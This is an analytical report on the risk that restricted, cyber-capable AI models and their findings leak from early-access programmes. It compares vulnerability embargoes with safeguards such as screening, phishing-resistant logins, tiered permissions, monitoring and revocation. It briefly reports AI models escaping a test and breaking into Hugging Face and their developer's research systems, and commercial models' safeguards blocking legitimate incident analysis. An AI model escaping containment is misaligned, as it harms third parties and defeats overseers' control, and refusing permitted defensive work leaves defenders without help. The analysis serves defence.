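In May, Microsoft named Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company, as the source of the problem. Microsoft found that the company had breached its non-disclosure agreement, and *MAPP Update* (2012) announced its removal from the programme. This is the clearest established case of a member breaking the programme's rules. The damage was limited because the code appeared after the patch and could crash a machine but not take it over.

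#### The 2025 inquiry

The suspected leak of 2025 was potentially much worse. It concerned flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents inside an organisation. Microsoft's patch of 8 July fixed the flaws only partly, and an emergency update followed on 20 July. By then hackers had reportedly broken into US federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero Day*, 2025).

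Suspicion fell on MAPP because of the timing. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Microsoft notified members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft's analysis, which ProPublica cites, found Chinese hackers exploiting SharePoint as early as 7 July, the day before the patch came out, so they could not have learned about the flaws from it. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro told Reuters that the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the information to build the exploits.

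Childs may be right, but nobody has publicly confirmed it. The hackers could have found the flaws themselves, and they had reason to look because a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin that May. The later attacks are even weaker evidence of a leak, because anyone could study the incomplete patch after 8 July.

Microsoft restricted some members anyway. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported in August that the company had investigated whether a leak led to the attacks, and had limited access in countries, including China, where companies must report vulnerabilities to their governments. The limits had quietly taken effect in July, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*.

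Under Microsoft's current published rules for the programme, these members get only general information, without sample attack code, six hours before the patches. Other members can earn 24 hours' notice, or five days' if they have a strong record of protecting customers and sharing data about threats. The restriction also addresses a problem that a non-disclosure agreement can't solve, which is that a company may have to break its promise to Microsoft to obey the law at home.

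MAPP's history allows a very rough estimate of a leak rate. If the program had 65 members throughout the period from October 2008 to July 2025, the total is about 13,000 member-months. One leak would be a rate of 0.008% per member per month, and two would be 0.015%. Both are below 0.02%, the simple model's lower illustrative rate. But the true rate could be much higher, because Microsoft can only count the leaks it notices. The rate for a restricted AI model could also be higher, because its recipients have access all the time, while MAPP members hold details of unpatched flaws for only part of each month.

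### Long and short embargoes

Spectre and Meltdown are processor flaws that let a program read memory it should not have access to, which may contain passwords or encryption keys. Google's researchers reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and Meltdown later. The companies agreed to go public on 9 January 2018, more than seven months after the first report, because they needed fixes from the makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services.

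The embargo ended six days early, largely because Linux developers had to fix Meltdown in public. They were rushing through a major change that isolated the kernel's memory and slowed many computers down, and outsiders began to ask why it was needed. On 26 December an AMD engineer proposed leaving AMD's processors out of the change because they don't let a program speculatively access memory reserved for the kernel. That explanation was a strong hint about how the attack worked on other processors.

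The technology site The Register reported an Intel design flaw on 2 January, and a researcher in Amsterdam posted evidence of a working attack before Google and the other companies announced the flaws on 3 January. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) explains that press reports and growing speculation had raised the risk that someone would exploit them.

Nobody had to break a promise for this to happen. The long embargo also hadn't given everyone time to prepare, since the developers of FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, learned of the flaws only in late December.

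#### The linux-distros list

The linux-distros mailing list, run by the security project Openwall, takes almost the opposite approach. Its twenty member organisations, including Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and Amazon, make "distributions", the complete versions of Linux that people install. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days, asks people not to request more, and prefers fewer than seven. The limit has hardly changed since Openwall (2012), which allowed up to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, to avoid disclosure just before a weekend.

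Applicants must show that they would use the early warning. They need at least a year's record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, because a distribution that takes much longer gains little from a week's notice. They must also serve users outside their own organisation, and a distribution that only repackages another one usually doesn't qualify. An existing member, or someone else who has been active on oss-security for years, must vouch for them. The discussion of each application is public.

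Members may share the information only with colleagues who need it to prepare the fix. They can't pass it to customers, hint at it or install an unexplained fix early, because an attacker could study the fix. If a member leaks something, it must immediately tell the person who reported the flaw and the rest of the list. The rules also cover the problem that ended the Meltdown embargo, which was a fix appearing in a public code repository. The list generally treats a flaw as public once that happens, with a few exceptions for the Linux kernel and the curl project.

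Two weeks would not have been enough to repair Spectre and Meltdown, but the list isn't meant to cover the whole repair. Anyone reporting a kernel flaw must tell the kernel's security team and wait for a fix before telling the distributions. A few people can therefore keep the secret for as long as the repair takes, while the larger group knows it for only a few days.

In the simple model, with a leak rate of 0.2% per member per month, 20 members who must keep a secret for 14 days have about a 2% chance of leaking it. With 100 members and ten weeks, the chance is about 37%.

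### The PHP leak

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026 its developers tried to coordinate a fix among nearly 100 vendors, but word of the flaw leaked before they had finished.

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the vulnerability in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it, and the security team could not agree on a fix. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a structural failure. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, reported a way to use the vulnerability to run code on a PHP server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security firm Wiz found another way to exploit it two weeks later.

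PHP's developers needed help to get the fix to users. They publish source code, which organisations such as Debian, Red Hat and Docker turn into the versions that people install. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) summarises an interview in which Dusch, of the PHP Foundation, said that OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team didn't know. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to protect sites that would be slow to update. So a large group had good reasons to know about the flaws.

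| Date and time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the flaw |
| 16 October | Chainguard, a maker of secure software packages, hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw itself |
| 17 October | Amazon records the first known attempt to exploit PHP's flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official identifiers start to circulate online |
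| 20 October, 21:57 | The first request resembling an exploit reaches decoy servers run by the security firm OffSeq |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed versions |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's developers release the patches, a day earlier than planned |

#### How the secret got out

Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the leak to a post on the technology forum Hacker News. The poster cited a "reliable source" and gave the number of flaws, their severity and the time of the planned announcement. The poster later said they hadn't known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The source may have been one of the vendors or someone a vendor had told. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws.

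None of this explained how to attack PHP, but Chainguard's experience suggests that a capable searcher may not need an explanation. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says that one of the original researchers told the company on 16 October that something was coming in PHP, and that Chainguard found the flaw that night using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports his account and the objections to it. Lorenc had an interest in making the flaw sound easy to find, because that was one of the reasons for releasing the fix early. Even so, a vague hint that was harmless when searching took months may now be enough for someone to find a flaw overnight.

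Lorenc also said that other vendors had confirmed exploits "in the wild", meaning attacks on real systems, and that the usual guidelines allow an early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the reports showed only probing and failed attempts. Barnes sides with Adermann and points out that someone is always probing, so no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it.

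The objection is reasonable, because Chainguard's release gave its own users a head start of about six hours and gave attackers a fix to study while other distributors were still packaging theirs. It is less clear how much harm the release did. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes two kinds of attack on its decoys, one first seen almost ten hours before Chainguard's release and the other more than two hours after the coordinated release. But OffSeq saw only nine source addresses, so it could easily have missed other activity.

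#### What attacks followed?

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches. The attempt came three days before the forum post, so the post can't have caused it. Someone may have leaked the details privately or found the flaw independently. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, when anyone could study them.

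On 21 October companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks by the next day, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. The German cybersecurity agency called the flaws "more complicated than expected to exploit" (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

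Successful attacks came to light later. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government. A week later, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described further attacks using a new chain of exploits.

The leak doesn't account for all of this. Vendors lost one day of preparation, and attackers would have had the patches to study by 22 October even without the leak. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins could mean that the preparation worked or that the flaws were hard to use, and the public record isn't enough to tell which.

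Sharing the work more widely also helped PHP's developers. They had known about the problem for two years and had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but they made the repair their top priority only when Calif and OpenAI reported the problem in August. Later reports from OpenAI and Wiz helped them understand its full impact, which mattered because the same mistake could occur in many places and missing one would have meant another emergency release.

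### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private and proves who sent them. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

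Intel had done nearly the reverse with Spectre and Meltdown. It told members of Congress in 2018 that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the flaws became public. An early warning lets a government protect its own networks, but acting on the warning without being noticed is hard.

On 2 December, three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency urged the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand attack by quantum computers. The warning gave outsiders a reason to suspect that somebody had found a weakness, even though it didn't describe one.

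Other statements narrowed down where the weakness might be. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI said it did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the work did not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance.

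Each of these statements was useful. Network operators need to know which systems are safe to move to, and the companies and the British agency also said that there was no immediate threat to the public. But a rival researcher who reads the statements together can learn that the weakness is mathematical, that it affects algorithms in current use, that it probably lies outside two important groups of methods, and that AI models can find it. Two companies had already found it separately, which suggests that a third could.

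That is still a much vaguer hint than the one Chainguard received, and checking a mathematical attack may be far harder than testing a suspected bug in PHP. But the secret would have to be kept for much longer. PHP's developers could release a patch ten weeks after Calif's report, whereas replacing an encryption method means changing software and equipment across the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their switch in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will probably take longer. Replacing the method also would not protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied.

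### What carries over to model access

A stolen login to a restricted model is usually worse than a leaked bug report. A leaked report loses its value as people install the patch, but an intruder with access to the model can keep finding new flaws until that access ends. Judging by what Glasswing's partners found in their first month, an intruder might find dozens of serious flaws in two weeks. The intruder would still know about them after the developer closed the account, and defenders would not know which ones to patch first.

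Findings are also easier to share selectively than access to the model. PHP's developers could tell Cloudflare about two flaws without telling it about any others. But a recipient who can give the model instructions may be able to search any software they can obtain, including other people's.

Embargoes also end on a date that the members choose, usually within days or weeks of the fix being ready. An early-access programme has no equivalent end date, because patching one flaw leaves the model as capable as before. Shorter secrecy periods can reduce the risk of findings leaking, but the risk from a recipient's login lasts until the developer closes the account or similar models become available to everyone.

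## Which safeguards lower the risk that each recipient adds?

Most safeguards in early-access programmes protect the recipient's account. They make it harder for an outsider to log in, limit what the model will do for an outsider who gets in, and help the developer detect and cut off the intrusion. This reduces access leaks and, to some extent, distillation. It does much less to prevent leaks of findings, because recipients keep their lists of unfixed flaws on their own systems, where the developer has little control.

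### Screening

Screening mainly keeps out impostors. Anthropic has found that they often set up fraudulent accounts through programmes for security researchers.

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals who apply must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. To apply for Defense Access, the lowest tier, applicants need only add a description of their security work and a statement about their account security.

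Red Team Access also requires evidence that the applicant does this work. A testing firm can point to an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A small firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence such as a redacted test report or a client reference. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every new applicant in depth with the US government.

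Anthropic also considers an applicant's circumstances. The early October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or legally compel the applicant to share access. Much the same worry led Microsoft to restrict members of its vulnerability-sharing programme in some countries. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI seems less cautious about such customers, and lists defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users.

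The main drawback for defenders is delay. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access.

Even two days can be too long during an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting the attacker's commands and code. The staff then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that they could run themselves, and within hours reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Ondrejka wants emergency admission for such cases. But someone could pose as the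 victim of an attack, so verifying organisations before they need help would be safer.

It is hard to tell how well screening works, because neither company's published rules include how many impostors it has caught or missed. Screening also can't stop a genuine employee from sharing access, which reportedly helped outsiders reach Mythos Preview in April.

### Logins and keys

In phishing, an attacker uses a fake login page to trick a user into entering their password. If the user also enters a one-time code, the attacker can pass it on to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant login prevents this with a hardware key or similar device that checks the site's address and won't respond to a fake one.

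OpenAI has required phishing-resistant login since 1 June for individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models. It said in May that organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on system, which gives staff one login for many services, was phishing-resistant. Since 1 September, every individual Daybreak account has needed a hardware security key. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant login for its two higher tiers and will extend the rule to Defense Access on 15 December.

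Programs need to log in too, and they often use an API key, a long string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. Defense Access currently allows only keys that expire within seven days, and it will stop allowing these keys too on 15 December. Anthropic recommends instead that the recipient's own cloud system confirm a program's identity, after which the program gets a credential that soon expires. Even a seven-day limit would have cut off the criminals in Anthropic's September report, who used a stolen API key for about three weeks, unless they could also steal the key that replaced it.

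These rules place a relatively small burden on defenders, who have to buy hardware keys, help people who lose them and rewrite some of their automated tools. This work is hardest for organisations with few technical staff.

Better logins could prevent many leaks. Suppose stolen passwords and keys cause half of all leaks, and better logins prevent 90% of those. The leak rate would fall by 45%, so a developer could admit about 1.8 times as many recipients at the same total risk. These numbers are illustrative, and neither company has reported how many account takeovers its rules have prevented. Better logins also don't stop insiders or malicious software that takes over a computer after its owner has logged in.

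### Graded permissions

If someone does steal a login, what they can do with it depends on the recipient's tier. Anthropic tested this on CyScenarioBench, a set of attacks that each take several stages. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports the results:

| Level of access | Trials that the safeguards blocked |
|---|---|
| Public model | All, at the first prompt |
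| Defense Access | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, the same success rate as with no safeguards. For this kind of attack, a stolen Red Team login is about as useful to an attacker as the unrestricted model, while a stolen Defense Access login is much less useful. Red Team Access still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware or damaging physical equipment.

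The published results don't show how well the blocks would stop a patient intruder who split an attack into innocent-looking steps. Defense Access also has to let people check whether a vulnerability is real, since that is much of what defenders do. Lower tiers therefore probably limit attacks more than they limit the search for new flaws.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block work that their tier allows, and a team whose work needs a higher tier has to go through the slower review.

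Permissions can also limit what the model does by itself. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI urged Daybreak customers who use its coding tool, Codex, to turn on a mode that checks risky actions before the model takes them and can block those that look destructive. But OpenAI doesn't require customers to use it, and this kind of check is more useful against accidents than against leaks.

### Limits on people, devices and volume

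Anthropic allows each organisation up to 75 approved users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, including administrators. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its teams lose access until the number of users is back within the limit. Under these caps, fifty organisations with Specialized Access could have at most 1,250 users in total, whereas one security chief guessed that thousands of people had access at the first group of Glasswing companies.

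Defense Access has no default cap on users, and on Anthropic's Team plan everyone in the organisation gets it automatically. Each of these logins is worth less to a thief, but there could be far more of them. Existing Glasswing members keep their old terms for the models they already use, so the new caps may not reduce the number of older logins.

Organisations in the two higher tiers must attest that their staff have passed background checks and use company accounts on devices the organisation controls, and that the organisation restricts what its network can send out. Specialized Access also requires single sign-on and malware protection. These are among the few rules that also reduce leaks of findings, because a bug report is harder to steal from a well-protected laptop on a restricted network. A bank probably does most of this already, but a small testing firm whose staff use their own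 laptops may have to buy laptops for them.

Anthropic's checklist has no rule about where users can log in from. Restricting logins to a recipient's own network would make a stolen password useless elsewhere, but it would hinder staff who respond to attacks while travelling. Requiring company devices provides some of the same protection with less inconvenience.

Usage limits matter most against distillation, which needs many answers from the model. The individual plans have such limits. On the Max plan, for example, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 could together use up to half of a customer's weekly allowance. But customers can pay to go beyond it, so the limit seems meant to ration computing power, not to provide security.

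A single low usage cap for everyone would hurt the defenders with the most code to scan. It would make more sense to set each recipient's cap slightly above its normal use and let recipients ask for more before a large scan. An attacker could still copy answers slowly, but the slower pace would give the developer more time to notice.

### Monitoring and private code

Both companies use automated classifiers to look for misuse, and Anthropic's programme also requires by default that people can review what the classifiers flag.

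Defenders make many of the same requests as attackers, so even a very accurate monitor would raise many false alarms. Suppose an intruder has taken over one account in a programme of 2,000 organisations, roughly the number OpenAI had approved by September. A monitor that wrongly flagged only 1% of honest organisations would raise about 20 false alarms. Someone would have to investigate each case, and a developer that automatically suspended flagged accounts would mostly cut off defenders.

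To investigate an alarm, the developer needs a record of what the user asked and what the model answered. That record may contain a recipient's private source code and details of flaws the recipient hasn't fixed. Keeping such records helps guard against access leaks, but it can make a finding leak worse, because a break-in at the developer could expose the findings of many organisations at once. Recipients therefore have a good reason to object to it.

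Anthropic requires recipients to let it retain their data, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without data retention. Automatic filters can still block their requests as they arrive, but nobody can review those requests later for patterns. If the exemptions go mostly to large companies with valuable code, Anthropic may have less information about some of attackers' main targets than about other accounts.

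Anthropic is working on a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. This would avoid collecting everyone's findings in one place. How well it works as a safeguard will depend on how quickly Anthropic can see the records when it suspects misuse, and on whether an intruder in the recipient's systems could delete them.

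Records are also useful after a leak. If an intruder has used a stolen login to look for vulnerabilities for two weeks, the developer can check the records to see what the model found and tell the affected maintainers which flaws to fix first.

### Subcontractors

Under Anthropic's Red Team rules, a company that hires outside testers can't give them logins. The testing firm must submit its own application, so Anthropic knows about it and puts it through the same checks. A security firm that wants to use its access for customer work needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic can remove it from the programme for serving customers without approval.

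This reduces access leaks by making it harder for logins to spread through a chain of suppliers. It also adds paperwork and makes new testers wait two weeks or more before they can start. Other suppliers are harder to control. A firm that runs a recipient's email or bug-tracking system may never touch the model, but its staff could still read findings about unfixed flaws. None of these rules covers the developer's own contractors, like the one reportedly involved in the Mythos Preview leak.

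### Cutting off access

Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Revoking access limits the damage from a leak but doesn't prevent one. An intruder who found serious flaws as fast as one of Glasswing's first partners, about 200 a month, would find about 90 if access was revoked after two weeks but only about 7 if it was revoked after a day. Most intruders would probably be slower, because the partners had large teams and their own source code, but revoking access sooner would reduce the number of flaws they found by the same proportion.

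The Mythos Preview leak suggests that most of the delay may come before anyone decides to revoke access. Credentials that expire quickly help because they can shut out some intruders nobody has noticed.

Suddenly cutting off access can hurt a defender who is responding to an attack. The developer could reduce this harm by suspending only the suspicious account or by moving the organisation to a lower tier while it investigates. Neither company has published how long it takes to act on a warning or how often it has withdrawn access.

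### Giving defenders results instead of the model

A developer can avoid many of these problems by not giving defenders a login. It can run the model itself and send them the findings, as Anthropic does with its free scans of open-source projects, or it can let a security firm run the model for them.

Anthropic distinguishes three ways for a firm to serve customers with the model. In a managed service, the firm's staff use the model, review the results and give customers the finished work. In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but can't give the model instructions or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for both, though it limits constrained products to Defense Access and requires data retention. In an unconstrained product, customers could give the model instructions, which Anthropic does not yet allow with its less restricted models.

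OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported on a partner programme that lets security vendors use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in what they sell. By September, partners had announced more than 35 such products and services, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

A shared centre could do the same for small public bodies. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which helps thousands of US public organisations, including utilities, hospitals and schools, deal with cyber threats. The pilot gives a first group of public sector and water system defenders Daybreak access, training and practical help. This still adds some logins, but MS-ISAC could in principle run scans for its members.

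#### Fewer logins but a bigger target

These arrangements greatly reduce the number of people who can use the model, but they also put many organisations' findings in one place. Suppose 100 small utilities could either each have their own login, with a leak rate of 0.2% a month, or all rely on one centre. Assume that a leak exposes both the login and all the findings stored with it.

| Arrangement | Chance of an access leak within 6 months | Average number of utilities whose findings leak |
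|---|---|---|
| 100 utilities with their own logins | 70% | 1.2 |
| One centre with a leak rate of 1% a month | 6% | 5.8 |
| One centre with a leak rate of 0.1% a month | 0.6% | 0.6 |

A centre that is five times as likely to leak as a single utility still makes an access leak much less likely, but it makes each utility's findings almost five times as likely to get out. To protect the findings as well, the centre has to be more secure than the average utility it serves. That seems achievable, since many small utilities have no security staff, but a centre holding the findings of 100 utilities would also attract more skilled attackers.

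Attackers already target security providers. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that when small operators are served through these providers, the providers take on more of the risk of poor oversight. It cites a report by the security firm Guardz that ranked abuse of remote monitoring and management tools as the largest threat campaign against computers and other devices. Providers use these tools to control their customers' machines, so someone who breaks into a provider may be able to exploit a flaw as well as read about it.

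A centre can limit the damage by storing each client's findings separately and deleting the details once the client has fixed the flaw. It can also avoid scanning faster than its clients can fix flaws. The number of unfixed findings it holds is roughly the number it finds each month multiplied by the average number of months a fix takes. If it finds 1,000 flaws a month and each takes three months to fix, it will hold about 3,000 at any time, and halving either number would halve what a thief could steal.

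### What Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government require

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that sets out a voluntary scheme for early access to models with advanced cyber skills. A developer can give the government access first and then work with it to choose "trusted partners", who would also get the model early. The order sets security terms for the government's own access but none for the partners.

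| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI | June executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Identity checks for all; proof of relevant work for higher tiers | Identity checks and legal declarations | Government helps choose partners; no criteria given |
| Login | Phishing-resistant for higher tiers, and for all from 15 December | Hardware keys for individuals; organisations could attest to phishing-resistant single sign-on under the May rules | Unspecified cybersecurity terms for the government; none for partners |
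| Staff and devices | Background checks and company devices for higher tiers | No such rules in its May or August announcements | Unspecified insider-risk terms for the government; none for partners |
| Monitoring | Data retention, with some exemptions | Monitoring; may limit use that it can't see | No terms |
| Withdrawing access | At any time, at Anthropic's discretion | No procedure in its May or August announcements | No terms |

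Anthropic's public rules are the most detailed, but some important parts are missing. Firms that offer a managed service must confirm six security commitments, which the application guide doesn't list. The security terms that Glasswing's first members accepted, which still apply to their older access, are not public either. OpenAI's contracts with organisations may require more than it has announced.

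The order also directs the government to set up a clearinghouse that would coordinate scans, confirm vulnerabilities and help distribute patches, with companies taking part voluntarily. This could keep companies from scanning the same code and reporting the same flaws. But the clearinghouse could also end up holding the largest collection of unfixed vulnerabilities anywhere, and the order sets no specific security rules for it.

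OpenAI has since asked for legal requirements in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint it published in October. It says governments should require four groups to secure the systems they control: the developers of the most advanced models, the services that host and run models, the organisations that offer models or AI applications to others, and users. Defenders in an early-access programme would count as users, and a vendor that built the model into a product would fall into the third group. Their duties would then no longer depend only on each developer's contracts.

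The blueprint uses the Hugging Face incident as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards. OpenAI admits that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The incident supports including developers in any such law. But a general duty to be secure would change little without specific requirements and someone to check them. Strict requirements could shut out the small organisations that OpenAI wants to help. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, with priority for defenders who have few security resources, and aimed for them to use the subsidised access within six months.

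### Does admission show that a recipient is careful?

Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that a business isn't necessarily ready to use cyber AI just because an AI vendor has admitted it, and that it needs guardrails of its own. A developer can confirm that a company exists and does security work without learning who can read its bug reports, how long it leaves serious flaws unfixed or whether it runs the model on important systems.

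Anthropic's rules partly address this by covering devices, networks and background checks as well as identity. An in-house red team can support its application with a certificate from an outside audit of its organisation's security, but it can use the cybersecurity section of the organisation's annual report instead. For most of the technical controls, Anthropic asks organisations only to attest that they have them. An attestation gives Anthropic grounds to act if it is false, but it doesn't show that the control works.

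Ondrejka replies differently, arguing that imperfect control is better than none. Attackers already use stolen accounts and unrestricted models that nobody oversees, so giving named defenders access and recording everything they do would be an improvement. Ondrejka, the technology chief of Onebrief, which makes planning software for military commands, acknowledges the company's commercial interest in the access rules.

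This is a good argument for admitting defenders, but it doesn't answer Kale's objection. Ondrejka would let each company's security norms govern what its defenders do with the model, instead of a list of permitted actions. That would make the recipient's internal controls even more important. Ondrejka also concedes that intruders steal credentials and insiders can misuse what they have, and says any scheme should deal with both directly.

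The objection matters most for leaks of findings. A developer can secure the login, restrict the model and watch how people use it, but only the recipient can protect a bug report it has saved. Developers could check a sample of recipients instead of relying on attestations. They could also require recipients to report break-ins immediately, as members of the linux-distros mailing list must report leaks. Anthropic's checklist for applicants has no such rule, although the terms they accept may include one.

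## How have governments changed who gets in?

Governments use restricted models to protect their own systems, and they also influence who else gets access to these models. The US government has had the most influence because Anthropic and OpenAI are both American companies. Its decisions in 2026 delayed access for some defenders, temporarily removed it for others and made allied governments wait.

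### The April objection

In late April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations to Project Glasswing, which then had about 50. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected partly because they worried that someone would misuse the model. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model less useful to the government, whose users included the National Security Agency (NSA).

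The security worry is about how many recipients there are and how far each can be trusted. In the simple model, going from 50 to 120 recipients raises the chance of a leak within six months from 45% to 76% if each recipient has a 0.2% chance of leaking each month, or from 6% to 13% if that chance is 0.02%. The leak on Glasswing's first day had made officials more anxious about adding members, although it reportedly came through one of Anthropic's contractors.

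The worry about computing power would apply even if all 70 organisations were perfectly secure. More hardware or a rule putting the government's requests first would solve it, but neither would make a leak less likely. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, the presidential adviser David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, and its new deals for more capacity would take time to deliver.

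Anthropic denied the second problem, a shortage of compute. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was discussing new members with the government. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, and The Next Web reported that it was considering raising money partly to run Mythos at scale. But in June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, twice as many as in the expansion the White House had opposed, so the objection seems to have delayed the expansion without shrinking it.

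### The June executive order

The voluntary scheme in President Trump's executive order of 2 June was meant to make such decisions more regular. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide whether a model's cyber skills make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

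The government's access comes with terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Including insider risk is reasonable, because a contractor exposed PRISM, the NSA surveillance programme in Grimes's data on exposed secrets, by taking documents about it and giving them to journalists.

The White House order does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. An earlier draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). If rivals will catch up six months after a model is ready, 30 days of government access leaves the trusted partners five months to use it for defence, while 90 days would leave them three. They lose less if the developer would have spent those weeks testing the model anyway.

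Getting access first lets agencies start repairing their own software. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and it can use a flaw for that only while the flaw is unpatched. The order doesn't require agencies to report the flaws they find to the software's makers. It does set up the vulnerability clearinghouse, and it directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. So the order could eventually bring in more defenders than it delays.

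### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. They finished on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the White House decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

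Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. During the government's 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees' access is limited. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets the limit on employees' access as applying to the developer's own staff.

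These precautions are sensible, but a government copy of the weights would give attackers another copy to steal. With the earlier illustrative figures, adding a fifth site to the existing four raises the chance of a weight leak within six months from 2.4% to 3.0%.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes sense because a developer may still be changing an earlier version's safeguards. But it puts the 30 days at the end of development, when they are most likely to delay other defenders' access.

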